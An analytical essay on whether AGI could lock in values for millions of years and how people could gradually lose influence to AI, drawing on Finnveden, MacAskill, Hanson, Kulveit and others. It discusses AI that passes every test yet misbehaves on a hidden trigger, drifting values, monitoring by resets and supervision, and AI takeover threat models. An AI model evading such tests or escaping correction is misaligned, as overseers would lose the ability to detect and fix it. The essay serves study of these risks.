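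The stored record also has to stay accurate, and this is the least controversial part of the argument. Suppose that each copy of a single digit has a 1% chance of damage every year, and that once a year a computer resets all the copies to the majority value. With three copies, the chance that the majority is wrong in a given year is about 1 in 3,400. With eleven copies, it is about 1 in 2 billion. Real hardware is far more reliable than this, and modern codes achieve the same protection with much less duplication. The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If all eleven copies were in one building, a meteorite that hit it would destroy them together, so the institution would have to keep them far apart. Then only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

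Everything else depends on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably for very capable systems. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem. It would need AI only about as capable as people. It could forbid rival systems, so its own AI could be slow and expensive, and its engineers could take as long as they liked to study how it worked. The AGI's values might not need to match the founders' exactly either. An AGI tasked with preventing the use of weapons of mass destruction can do most of its job even if it judges some borderline cases differently from its makers.

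This last point is in some tension with the claim that AGI could preserve very nuanced values. An AGI that mostly shared its founders' values would preserve its own version of them, including any mistakes, and the founders might not notice the difference until they could no longer correct it. If alignment failed more seriously, Finnveden and colleagues expect that AI systems with other goals would probably rule the world, with no return to ordinary politics.

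### Keeping later versions faithful

Error correction protects stored data, but it cannot stop a working AGI's values from changing. An AGI told to preserve democracy might have to decide whether a person who makes a million digital copies of herself gets a million votes. To decide, it would have to learn a lot about its new circumstances, and what it learned might also change its values. In people, values and knowledge are hard to separate, and the same may be true of AGI.

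Finnveden and colleagues suggest several ways to limit this drift. For an important decision, the institution could run many unchanged copies of the original, brief each one differently, let them argue and take a majority vote. For routine work, it could reset systems to a tested state as often as possible. Where a task required long experience, less experienced copies could supervise the system doing it. Before trusting any system, the institution could test how that system behaved in a simulated crisis.

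A system might still pass every test and misbehave later. For example, it might act badly only when shown the factors of a particular enormous number. It could easily check that the factors were correct, but its testers have no practical way to calculate them, so they could not recreate the situation in a test. Finnveden and colleagues respond that supervisors could step in whenever something unprecedented happened, and that inspecting a system's internal workings might reveal its intentions. The second remedy depends on advances in understanding AI systems, and these may not happen.

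An institution that feared drift above all else could forbid philosophical enquiry, or halt technological progress so that no unfamiliar questions arose. Either would make stability easier for a long time, but a society that never learned to leave Earth would die with the planet. Some of these methods could also be cruel if the AI systems have experiences of their own. If everyone who thinks hard enough about ethics eventually reaches similar conclusions, only institutions that avoided such thinking could stay fixed on other values.

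### Keeping everyone else from interfering

The last part of the argument assumes that the institution already has uncontested economic and military dominance. Natural disasters would then be a minor threat. Ord puts the risk that they permanently destroy civilisation at about 1 in 10,000 per century. The worst of them would do their damage mainly by darkening the sky and killing crops, which an AI civilisation with nuclear power would not need.

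People would be harder to control, though the institution would no longer depend on their work or loyalty. It would have to stop them from building weapons that could destroy it everywhere at once, creating a rival power, or settling unclaimed parts of space. In the extreme case, it could assign an AI guard to every person. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that renting chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching 8 billion people round the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or around seven times world economic output. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. Even at the slowest of these rates, two more decades would bring the cost down to about $20 trillion a year, and the institution could probably manage with much less surveillance.

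They are less sure about computer security, since a single successful attack might do more damage in a centralised world than in a divided one. They also make an exception for alien civilisations, which might be stronger than anything from Earth. The best models they know of predict that the first sighting of another civilisation is billions of years away.

Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and outside interference solid and those about alignment and drift less certain. They are most confident that a society could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because a completely stagnant one could do so. Ignoring possible interference by aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. These are judgements about feasibility, and the paper says very little about how likely anyone is to create such a society.

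### Rulers who live for ever and subjects who agree

Besides an institution run by AGI, the mechanisms MacAskill describes include immortality, through medicine or by moving a mind onto a computer. He imagines Stalin uploading himself in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Sandberg's figure of four years suggests that a longer life alone would not have helped Stalin much. The copies would have mattered more, because a coup is a much smaller threat to a regime staffed by copies of its leader, although the copies might disagree about which of them should be in charge.

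A ruler could also design the next generation. MacAskill expects that most minds people create after AGI will be AI systems, whose makers will choose the AIs' preferences, and parents may eventually be able to do the same for their children. A dictator whose subjects all sincerely supported the regime would have little need for secret police. Even in a free society, parents could unintentionally end moral progress by making sure their children agreed with them. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones replace them, and moral progress may work similarly.

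Values might also become locked in without anyone designing people to hold them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models how a population's norms change when its members use AI frequently. It finds that value lock-in is a prominent risk when alignment does not adapt as norms change. The result comes from equations and simulations under a range of starting assumptions, so it shows how lock-in could happen, but only evidence from real populations could show that it does.

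People might also make their own beliefs permanent. With a good enough understanding of the brain, or of the software for digital people, a believer could make her faith immune to evidence, and a party member could do the same with his political beliefs to prove his loyalty. Some of these changes would make people less likely to undo them. For example, someone who makes himself want to obey a teacher, and want to keep that desire, is unlikely ever to reverse the choice. This affects the long-term future only if people who modify themselves this way hold power for a very long time.

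### One ruler, or several with binding agreements

If one government came to rule the whole world, with or without a dictator, it would no longer face the pressure from outside rivals that has brought down many regimes. Although a world dictator might still give up power or reconsider what to value, MacAskill points out that they may well want to entrench their power. He also expects serious reflection to become less likely, because moral progress often depends on having to answer critics, and a dictator can ignore them. He thinks the people most likely to seize absolute power are more sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative and callous than average.

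An arrangement might become permanent even without a single ruler. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest that AI could let countries make commitments they could never take back, such as a promise to retaliate against an attack even if doing so would bring them great harm. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty by building its terms into all their military and police systems. Each would need to inspect the other's AI and confirm that it would obey the treaty, which nobody can do today.

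Several independent powers could also last indefinitely if none of them could conquer any other. Military writers call a situation defence-dominant when it is much easier to hold territory than to take it. This has never lasted on Earth, where castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until attackers found ways to overcome them. But once all major technologies had been invented, no new weapons could upset the balance, and MacAskill thinks it plausible that defenders would have the advantage in space.

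In that case the first division of the stars could last as long as the stars do. If settlers may keep whatever they reach first, the groups that are strongest when settlement begins will own almost everything from then on. If governments auction star systems, the richest bidders will. Under a fairer procedure, any mistake its designers had made about fairness would also have lasting effects. Owners could later sell or give away their stars, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one.

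Space settlement could begin soon after AGI. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would provide enough energy to send small, extremely fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Each would carry an AGI and tiny robots that could build an industry on arrival. This estimate covers only energy, and nobody has built any part of such a craft or found a way to collect the Sun's output on that scale. It is also unknown whether defence would have the advantage once every weapon that physics allows has been invented.

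### How a short hold on power could become a long one

Leaders would not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can keep power for ten years. They use those years to secure power for the next 20, and those 20 to secure it for the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could then come long before anyone knew how to make a regime permanent, and it might have passed already. If the United States developed superintelligence first and built its liberal values into institutions run by AGI, the people who wrote its constitution in 1787 would have shaped the long-term future.

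A hypothetical example shows why the idea is powerful. A regime with a 5% chance of falling in every decade would almost certainly fall within a million years. Suppose instead that the 5% risk applies to periods that double in length, starting with a decade. The regime would then need to survive only 17 periods to last a million years, and its chance of doing so would be about 42%. Lasting a billion years would take 27 periods, with a chance of about 25%. If the risk also halved from each period to the next, the chance that the regime would never fall would be about 90%.

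The arithmetic works only if each period in power secures a longer one. Past rulers also tried to use their time in power to extend it, but their hold usually weakened. For MacAskill's argument to succeed, technology has to change that pattern.

He thinks it probably could. He expects AGI this century and cites August 2025 forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus that gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045. He expects rapid technological growth to follow, with one country or alliance pulling far ahead. Its leaders would want surveillance to protect themselves from new weapons and new ideologies, and indefinite lifespans would give them a selfish reason to plan ahead. He also notes that rulers have often tried to entrench their beliefs by force. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared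 from Europe.

History offers better evidence that rulers wanted to make their arrangements permanent than that they succeeded. Without AI, they have found it much easier to destroy something permanently than to preserve it. Mary I burned Protestants and made the English attend Catholic Mass, but within a few years Elizabeth I had outlawed the Mass. The crusade did permanently destroy a religion, but the Reformation later broke the Church's own monopoly in western Europe.

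MacAskill thinks the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. For a future equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, expected variance would fall by a third if events this century moved the odds from 50:50 to about 79:21 in either direction. Most of the uncertainty would remain, but this would be a very large change for a single century. The estimate is MacAskill's personal judgement. He does not calculate it from the mechanisms, and someone who accepted that all of them are possible could reasonably choose a much lower figure.

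### Whether the effects would wash out

Many people doubt that anything done now, short of causing extinction, could make a predictable difference to the distant future, because they expect later events to wash out the effects. *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"* (Webb 2021) models an altruist who receives noisy signals about how much good each option will do. The noise grows as the altruist looks further ahead. If it grows fast enough, the altruist should choose based on near-term effects, even though more is at stake later.

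MacAskill says an effect escapes this objection only if it could easily not have happened, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole future, and changes how well people should expect that future to go. The second condition is extremely demanding, as this table shows for a risk that stays the same in every century.

| Chance per century that the arrangement ends | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts a million years | Lasts a billion years |
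|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.1% | practically zero | practically zero |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | practically zero | practically zero |
| 1 in a million | over 99.9% | 99% | 0.005% |
| 1 in a billion | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99% |

A regime with a 1% chance of ending each century would be extremely stable by historical standards, yet it would almost certainly end within a million years. To count as permanent on that scale, an arrangement would have to be thousands of times more stable. Finnveden and colleagues give reasons to think AGI could make this possible, but nobody has experience with risks that small, and a single overlooked cause of change could invalidate the estimate. Lasting a thousand years would require much less stability, and misrule of that length would still be a very serious loss to the people who lived under it.

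Tarsney points out in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that for an action to make a lasting difference, the alternative it prevents must be durable, as well as the arrangement it produces. An action that only brings forward what would have happened anyway has no lasting effect.

Tarsney also distinguishes being unable to affect the far future from being unable to tell which actions would improve it. AGI institutions would greatly increase people's power over the far future, but would add less to their knowledge of how to improve it. Schwitzgebel, in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, argues that nobody can justifiably believe that their actions now will have a noticeable good effect in a billion years. He doubts that people can even tell whether a nuclear war would make things better or worse over that period. MacAskill answers that people can foresee whether some events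 would make the far future better or worse. A world dictatorship, for instance, would probably be worse than shared power, for the reasons he gives about who becomes a dictator.

That answer is more convincing for a few extreme events than for ordinary policy. Tarsney's own models give mixed support for concentrating on the far future. The case looks strong to someone willing to act on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, but on some plausible assumptions it depends heavily on those probabilities.

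### Whether history will go on as before

MacAskill argues that civilisation could settle into a lasting state even though it has been in constant flux so far, just as a roulette ball always settles in one slot after an unpredictable spin. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he compared society to molten glass that people can still shape but that may one day set. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, treats this pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity" as one of the book's contentious claims.

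MacAskill's images illustrate his claim but are not evidence for it. People know that roulette balls stop because they have watched many of them, but there has been only one global civilisation. The sceptic's evidence is also limited, because a long record of change is good evidence of future change only while the causes of change remain. The disagreement is therefore about whether AI will remove those causes.

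Karnofsky argues that a society able to lock itself in can decide against it one year and reconsider the next, but once it locks itself in, it may never get to choose again. Even a small yearly chance of lock-in therefore becomes a near certainty over a long enough period. This assumes that the yearly chance never falls to zero, as it might if people found a dependable way to prevent lock-in, though that safeguard would itself be a kind of lock-in.

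### Hanson's objections

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review of the book, Robin Hanson argues that immortality supports the case for value lock-in much less than MacAskill needs it to. Firms, clubs, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. Software does not die either, but it decays and people keep rewriting it. Immortality also does not give anyone control of the world, since immortals could keep competing with one another.

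The proposals for resets, supervision and majority votes are a fair reply to the first part of this objection. An institution run by AGI might be able to bring back its founders and ask whether it has strayed from its purpose, which a club cannot do. Hanson doubts that designers can neatly separate an AGI's values from the rest of its thinking. The scheme proposed by Finnveden and colleagues does not rely on this separation, but it would be much easier to trust if designers could achieve it.

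Hanson's main objection is to the takeover itself. He thinks only one of MacAskill's scenarios comes close to showing how one power could impose its values everywhere. In that scenario, a single AI very quickly becomes more capable than all of humanity combined, and Hanson is sceptical of it. Karnofsky agrees that competition between societies is the cause of change that technology is least likely to remove, but he suggests three ways it might end. Whoever develops advanced AI a few months early could gain the equivalent of centuries of progress, the great powers could agree to divide the galaxy, or settlements in space might prove too hard to attack. Only the first resembles the scenario Hanson doubts.

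Competition might also continue and still lead to a predictable outcome. Hanson distinguishes a takeover from a slower process in which rival values compete until the fittest become the most common. Karnofsky imagines digital beings under constant military pressure, with the hardest-working and most aggressive gradually filling the galaxy. No one would have chosen that future, but those living in it couldn't safely change course. He says he is far from confident about any of this.

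Hanson adds that a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years, so its rule would not last for ever. Finnveden and colleagues accept this and make an exception for it. The exception makes little difference to anyone concerned with the next thousand or million years.

### Distance

Space settlement could make an arrangement harder to preserve. A radio signal takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so no central authority could supervise settlers on the far side or answer their questions in time. Each colony might come to govern itself, as colonies on Earth did.

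Finnveden and colleagues reply that each expedition could carry a complete copy of the founding values and an agreed procedure for settling differences if two branches met. A civilisation that only wanted to outlive Earth could also stay within a few neighbouring star systems, where messages take years instead of millennia. Distance may eventually help, because in about 150 billion years the expansion of the universe will have made it impossible to travel beyond a few dozen nearby galaxies. An institution that controlled such a group would never meet an outsider again.

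The reply depends heavily on the claim that values will not drift. On Earth, an institution can compare a suspect system with thousands of others and correct it. A distant colony has to do this by itself, and if all its systems make the same mistake, nobody outside will notice for tens of thousands of years. Local supervision in every colony therefore has to be almost perfect for as long as the original arrangement is supposed to last.

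### Locking in something worth keeping

The same methods could protect good arrangements. For basic human rights to survive for a million years, they would have to withstand every future demagogue, and a permanent ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation would have to work every time. Finnveden and colleagues add that some stability may be necessary to prevent a worse lock-in later, because a society that leaves everything open to change is vulnerable to a group that wants to make its own rule permanent. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox.

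Locking in anyone's current idea of a perfect society would be risky. MacAskill told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in February 2026 that doing so could make permanent some errors that nobody can yet see. A Victorian committee drawing up a perfect constitution would have made mistakes that are obvious now, and there is no reason to think the present generation would avoid mistakes of its own. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that could be changed only through a few approved processes, such as voting or moral reflection. For example, AGI could make a violent revolution impossible and still obey the result of an election.

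Hanson thinks this underestimates the danger, because any central power strong enough to limit competition between countries, or to protect centuries of calm reflection, could also freeze the values it happens to favour. He guesses that values would converge much faster under such a power than under open competition. MacAskill could answer that open competition also selects values, and rewards strength more reliably than being right.

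Even a modest guarantee would involve large decisions. An AGI that protected free elections permanently would need enough force to stop a coup, a definition of an election, and a rule about who may vote, including whether digital minds may. It would also need a policy for cases where most voters wanted to abolish elections. Refusing would mean overruling the people it was built to serve, but agreeing could mean they never vote again.

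## How people could lose influence without a single disaster

People could lose their influence without anyone planning it, as firms, ministries and households each hand work to AI because it is cheaper or better. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen without a sudden jump in what AI can do or any AI system that seeks power. It could happen even if every system did what its operator asked.

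Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, cultures and governments currently serve people fairly well. One reason is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, suing, striking or shopping elsewhere. Another is that these systems need human work and cooperation to run, so whoever is in charge has to keep most people healthy, trained and willing. They think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it. AI that could do nearly all work would end the dependence. It would also weaken deliberate steering, because a threat to withhold work or money works only if somebody needs them.

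### Work and spending

Consumer spending is about 70% of the United States economy, and the share paid to workers has stayed near 60% for over a century. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because she earns wages herself. If AI did the work, the money that now goes to workers would go to whoever owned the AI, and firms would have less reason to make what she wants.

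Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, describe how this might begin in large office-based companies. A company finds that AI can do the simplest tasks of its junior analysts, so it stops recruiting graduates but dismisses nobody. After a bad quarter it lays off the remaining junior staff. As AI improves, the same thing happens to managers, until only the top executives are left. Drago and Laine suggest that some boards would then replace the executives too, though they call this their most speculative claim. They accept that regulation, unions and sceptical managers could slow the process, but a company that holds out risks losing to rivals that automate.

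People might get little warning from their wages. In simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, which both works draw on, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI can do every task. If automation stalls with some tasks still left to people, wages fall sharply and later recover.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, through investments or government payments, but they direct a shrinking share of an economy that mostly serves other purposes. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's authors, told Wiblin in August 2025 that a long, comfortable period might separate the two, lasting until the machine economy had grown enough to make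 some basic resource scarce.

Strikes will probably be the first remedy to fail, one occupation at a time, because they work only while replacing the strikers costs more than meeting their demands. Boycotts should last longer, because they work as long as households account for a large share of sales. Customers who dislike one AI supplier can switch to another, but this protects them only while the suppliers differ in ways that matter to them and they can still judge the suppliers' work. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) attributes humanity's past resilience to having many separate parts that failed in different ways. If most firms came to rely on a few similar AI models, that variety would shrink and customers would gain less by switching.

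### Skills and institutional memory

A firm could also go back to employing people if somebody still knew how to do the work. Drago and Laine expect entry-level jobs to disappear first. Employees learn how a company operates in those jobs, and some of them later manage it. A company that stops hiring graduates in 2027 may have very few experienced managers in 2047. Kulveit and colleagues add that students and employers have less reason to pay for training once they expect AI to take over a task, so the skills may start to disappear before the AI arrives.

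People can lose the ability to take work back from AI while they are still officially in charge of it. A tax inspector might have full legal authority to overrule an AI system's assessments. If nobody in her office has prepared an assessment by hand for fifteen years, she can reject the system's answer but cannot produce a better one, and the obvious way to check it is to ask another AI.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) models a similar decline inside governments. Each visible crisis pulls analysts and money away from long-term planning, officials delegate more to AI to keep up, and expertise eventually falls so low that no institution will pay to rebuild it. In the simulations this takes 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if people have formal procedures for contesting decisions. These figures are a hypothesis, because they depend on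 assumptions about how fast expertise decays and how strongly the effects reinforce each other. The model also assumes that governments would stop rebuilding lost expertise, although they sometimes do so today, slowly and expensively, after an embarrassing failure.

### Ideas that no longer need people

Beliefs and customs have always depended on people to spread them. Many harmful ones have spread anyway, but a belief that ruined the community holding it tended to disappear with that community. AI systems can now write, recommend and respond to one another's output, so an idea might spread widely without doing people any good.

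Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, occasionally hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, journalists wrote about them, and the text became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was slight, and people did most of the spreading. AI companies now usually adjust their products to prevent such behaviour, so the episode is also evidence that the problem can be corrected.

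Human culture could flourish and still lose influence. Many Indigenous artists in North America have better tools and larger audiences than their predecessors, yet their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live. Similarly, people might write more novels than ever while AI systems produce most of the news, teaching and entertainment that shapes opinion.

People can resist AI's influence on culture by arguing, by teaching their children differently, or by turning the systems off. Societies have slowly learned to be wary of spam and online propaganda, and they may learn to handle AI companions and deepfakes. Resistance weakens if new forms of persuasion appear faster than people learn to recognise them, or if refusing to use AI cuts someone off from friends and work. This kind of resistance is harder to judge than the economic remedies because culture also shapes what people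 want. A population that has come to prefer AI companions may have lost something, or it may have changed its mind. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that this complicates their analysis.

### Governments that no longer need citizens

Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, workers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical research suggesting that this need encouraged rulers to build schools and extend political rights. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and automated forces kept order, a government would lose much less by neglecting its citizens.

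The early stages might be popular, with less crime, less petty corruption and better services. Elections would continue, but ministers might rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law meant, and citizens who objected would need AI to understand the government's reply.

Elections could lose their influence over policy without being rigged if foreign competition keeps every government from doing what voters want. Duvenaud expects every party to face this pressure, so that voters keep electing candidates who promise to protect human jobs and those candidates keep failing to slow automation. He is not particularly worried that one party will entrench itself. Trade already limits what one country can do about wages and taxes, but governments' policies still differ a great deal, so competition would have to become much harsher than it is now for this to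 happen.

Duvenaud also expects governments to restrict protest. A state can tolerate some people blocking roads when most of the population has jobs to go to, but perhaps not if 30% or 40% of people could do it every day. Wiblin pointed out the tension in saying that people will lose power because they have become such effective activists. Duvenaud agreed that their activism would be the immediate cause. The outcome could easily go the other way, and Drago and Laine allow that people without jobs might put their time into a political movement that wins. Much would depend on whether the police and army had already been automated.

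Law can reverse a change as long as legislators can pass a statute and officials can enforce it, and some American politicians are trying to use it this way. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a bill that would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed a separate fund, financed by technology firms, to support workers and infrastructure. These proposals are evidence that ordinary politics can still address the subject, but legislators would have to pass them over the objections of some very rich companies.

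### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already get most of their income from sources that their citizens do little to produce. Political scientists call them rentier states, and many have suffered from the "resource curse", in which countries rich in oil or minerals grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Drago and Laine argue that AI could create a similar "intelligence curse". A government funded by oil gains little by educating its people, and one funded by AI companies might gain even less.

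Drago and Laine would take it as evidence of the curse if other countries' budgets began to depend on revenue from AI the way Norway's and Saudi Arabia's depend on oil. Oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. By comparison, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in 2022 in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

The record of oil states is more mixed than the term "resource curse" suggests. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then spent decades under a single autocrat. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 to only 109, and most people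 remained in abject poverty. *Position* (2026), which uses the comparison to argue for taxing AI before governments lose interest in doing so, lists Oman among the states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with the country's fall in child deaths.

Eibl and Hertog think rulers decide how much to spend on welfare partly by judging what threatens their hold on power. If they are right, even a ruler who relies on oil money instead of taxes may have reason to build hospitals, because that ruler still needs human soldiers and has to worry about an uprising. AI could remove the need for soldiers and the threat of an uprising, along with the need for taxpayers.

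Norway is a more hopeful case. It had a stable democracy and a competent civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth over $300,000 for every citizen. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. They doubt that democracy would offer the same protection against the effects of AI, because oil runs out and oil states still need people to run the army and the ministries. Their doubt is reasonable, but no country has yet lived on AI revenue, so the oil states show how incentives can change but not how strong the effect of AI would be.

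### Whether inherited wealth would fix people's positions

Talent is hard to buy. Rich investors often can't recognise a gifted founder or scientist, there are few of them to hire, and many care more about their work than their salary. This lets talented people who start with nothing gain influence. Drago and Laine argue that AI would end this, because anyone with enough money could run a thousand copies of an excellent AI researcher, and people without money couldn't compete. A family might then be powerful because an uncle had worked at OpenAI before AI took over most jobs.

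Taxes could redistribute the wealth, but Drago and Laine doubt that governments would impose them. They rely on *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality that concludes that only total war, violent revolution, state collapse and pandemics have ever greatly reduced it. Even in their best case, a richer version of Norway where everyone lives well, most people could affect little beyond their own social circle.

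### How a loss in one place weakens the remedy in another

Governments regulate markets, voters replace governments, and public opinion restrains both. These checks can keep a failure in one place from spreading, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence can also run the other way, so that companies shape the governments and public opinion that restrain them. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to shape laws and public attitudes. Companies that grew rich by replacing workers could use the money to defend the practice, and each success would give them more to spend.

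A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. Suppose wages collapse and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone a basic income. People can buy food again, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Duvenaud adds that if the budget is fixed, every group has a reason to argue that others deserve less.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares a basic income with a policy that gives everyone a share of capital. In its model, transformative AI pushes capital's share of income towards 100%, so only the ownership of capital matters in the long run. The two policies can produce identical after-tax incomes if the basic income rises in line with total capital income. But ownership stays highly concentrated under the basic income, so a later government could end the payments by changing a budget, whereas it would have to confiscate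 property to undo the sharing of capital. In the model, a tax on AI services, which *Position* recommends, would also eventually become irrelevant, because AI software's share of output shrinks towards zero.

Some researchers put high probabilities on this process ending badly, though their figures are personal judgements. Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, gave a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AGI in a way that leads to extinction. Duvenaud gives a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100, though he thinks the most likely future is one where an AI takeover interrupts the gradual process.

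### Competition that nobody chose

Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* makes a separate argument that does not depend on machines replacing workers. It defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The main historical example is farming. Early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming produced more food from the same land. Farming societies grew larger and won fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, though nobody had decided that this should happen.

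The galaxy of hard-working, aggressive digital beings that Karnofsky imagines would be another such future. Assadi adds that digital minds able to copy and modify themselves might lose any trait that did not help them compete. Competition would then have changed the decision-makers' values, so even if they later stopped competing, they would choose a different future from the one people today would want. If the result fell drastically short of what was possible, it would count as "value erosion", a term coined by the political scientist Allan Dafoe. Assadi takes no position on how good or bad such a future would be.

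Three things could prevent it: a world government, strong cooperation between independent powers, or an advantage for defenders so great that a society could ignore its rivals. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of them, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong cooperation, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of the others).

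With invented probabilities of 80%, 70% and 50%, the minimum is 28%. This assumes that neither extinction nor an AI takeover comes first. A 20% chance of one of those would reduce the minimum to about 22%. Assadi concludes that only someone very confident that at least one of the three will exist can dismiss the possibility. But moderate optimism about each of them is enough to produce that confidence. For example, if each probability were 35%, the minimum would be about 4%.

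Cooperation has sometimes worked without a central authority. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, agreed to limit licences and divided the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting spots, moved one spot along each day and policed the system themselves. Great powers would find it harder to check on one another. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants hid flaws in innocent-looking software for verifying that a country had dismantled its nuclear warheads. The winning program could be made to accept an object containing very little nuclear material as a real warhead.

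Competition does not currently dictate everything. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which Assadi thinks makes their economies less competitive. Rich societies can afford such choices, and technology changes too quickly for the most competitive practices to displace the rest. Assadi expects both conditions to weaken if growth ever reaches its limits. If competition came to control events more firmly, people could also achieve less by deciding to resist it.

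### Whether owning the machines would be enough

Wiblin objected to Duvenaud that if people own all the AI systems, the profits will go to people, who will be richer and in that sense more powerful than ever. Duvenaud replied that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings likewise began with absolute power and ended up as figureheads. He thinks people who own an economy they neither run nor understand would be similarly vulnerable. But he concedes that they might keep collecting a small rent forever, and says he has no "slam-dunk story" for why they wouldn't.

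His examples create a difficulty for Drago and Laine. If owners tend to lose their position when the economy changes, inherited capital will not make social positions permanent. If their position is secure, then property rights are durable, and spreading ownership widely would protect people who no longer work. Both arguments could be right only if a few large owners who control AI companies kept their power while millions of small shareholders lost theirs, which is possible but needs a separate argument.

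Property protects only people who own some. In one version of the model from *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), automation raises total consumption, but low-skilled households with little wealth consume less than they would without it. Preventing automation would protect their pay, but total consumption would be about 15% lower and the capital stock 39% lower.

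### Whether AI could help people resist

AI might also make people harder to sideline. A system that faithfully served its user could explain a law to her, warn her that a policy would weaken her position, and negotiate for her with companies and officials. Kulveit and colleagues include such AI delegates among their proposals, but caution that good advice to each person does not solve a problem of competition. An honest adviser might tell a manager that everyone would be better off if all firms kept people in charge, but that her own firm will fail if it does so alone.

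That reservation holds only if firms and countries cannot reach an agreement, and better advisers might help them reach one. The result probably depends on timing, because AI delegates would be most useful while their users still had votes, money or labour to bargain with.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technological progress will continue without interruption. If AI stopped improving while people were still better at some essential tasks, people would keep some of their leverage, as they do in the simulation where wages recover.

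### Delegation and the loss of control

People can hand over a task without losing control of it. Airline passengers trust the pilot with their safety, but regulators can ground the airline. A board lets a chief executive run the company and can dismiss her if it chooses. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. By that definition, people could delegate most of their work and keep control, as long as they could still change the goals it served.

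Dependence on AI does not by itself amount to permanent disempowerment as Sienicki and Sienicki define it. They place influence on a scale from 0 to 1, but note that any score involves judgements about which decisions matter, and that a single number cannot show who holds that influence. A society in which a thousand shareholders controlled everything could still score well.

The best-known figures from 2026 measure how much work people delegate to AI. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In September it reported that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The change is very fast, but the figures describe one company, which sells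 Claude and used its own models to produce the ratings behind the research figure. They do not show who chose the aims of the work or whether the staff could still do it themselves. An AI developer is also likely to delegate to AI sooner than a hospital or a court.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) searched a large collection of real conversations with AI assistants for cases in which relying on the assistant might distort a user's beliefs or lead her to act against her own values. The potential for this rose over time in conversations that users had rated, but the cause is uncertain, and people who rate conversations may not be typical users. The paper also suggests that teams of people and AI whose work had drifted from human values could still outcompete people working alone, though it does not show that this has happened. Such competition would connect these individual cases to a wider loss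 of human influence.

### What would show that people were losing influence

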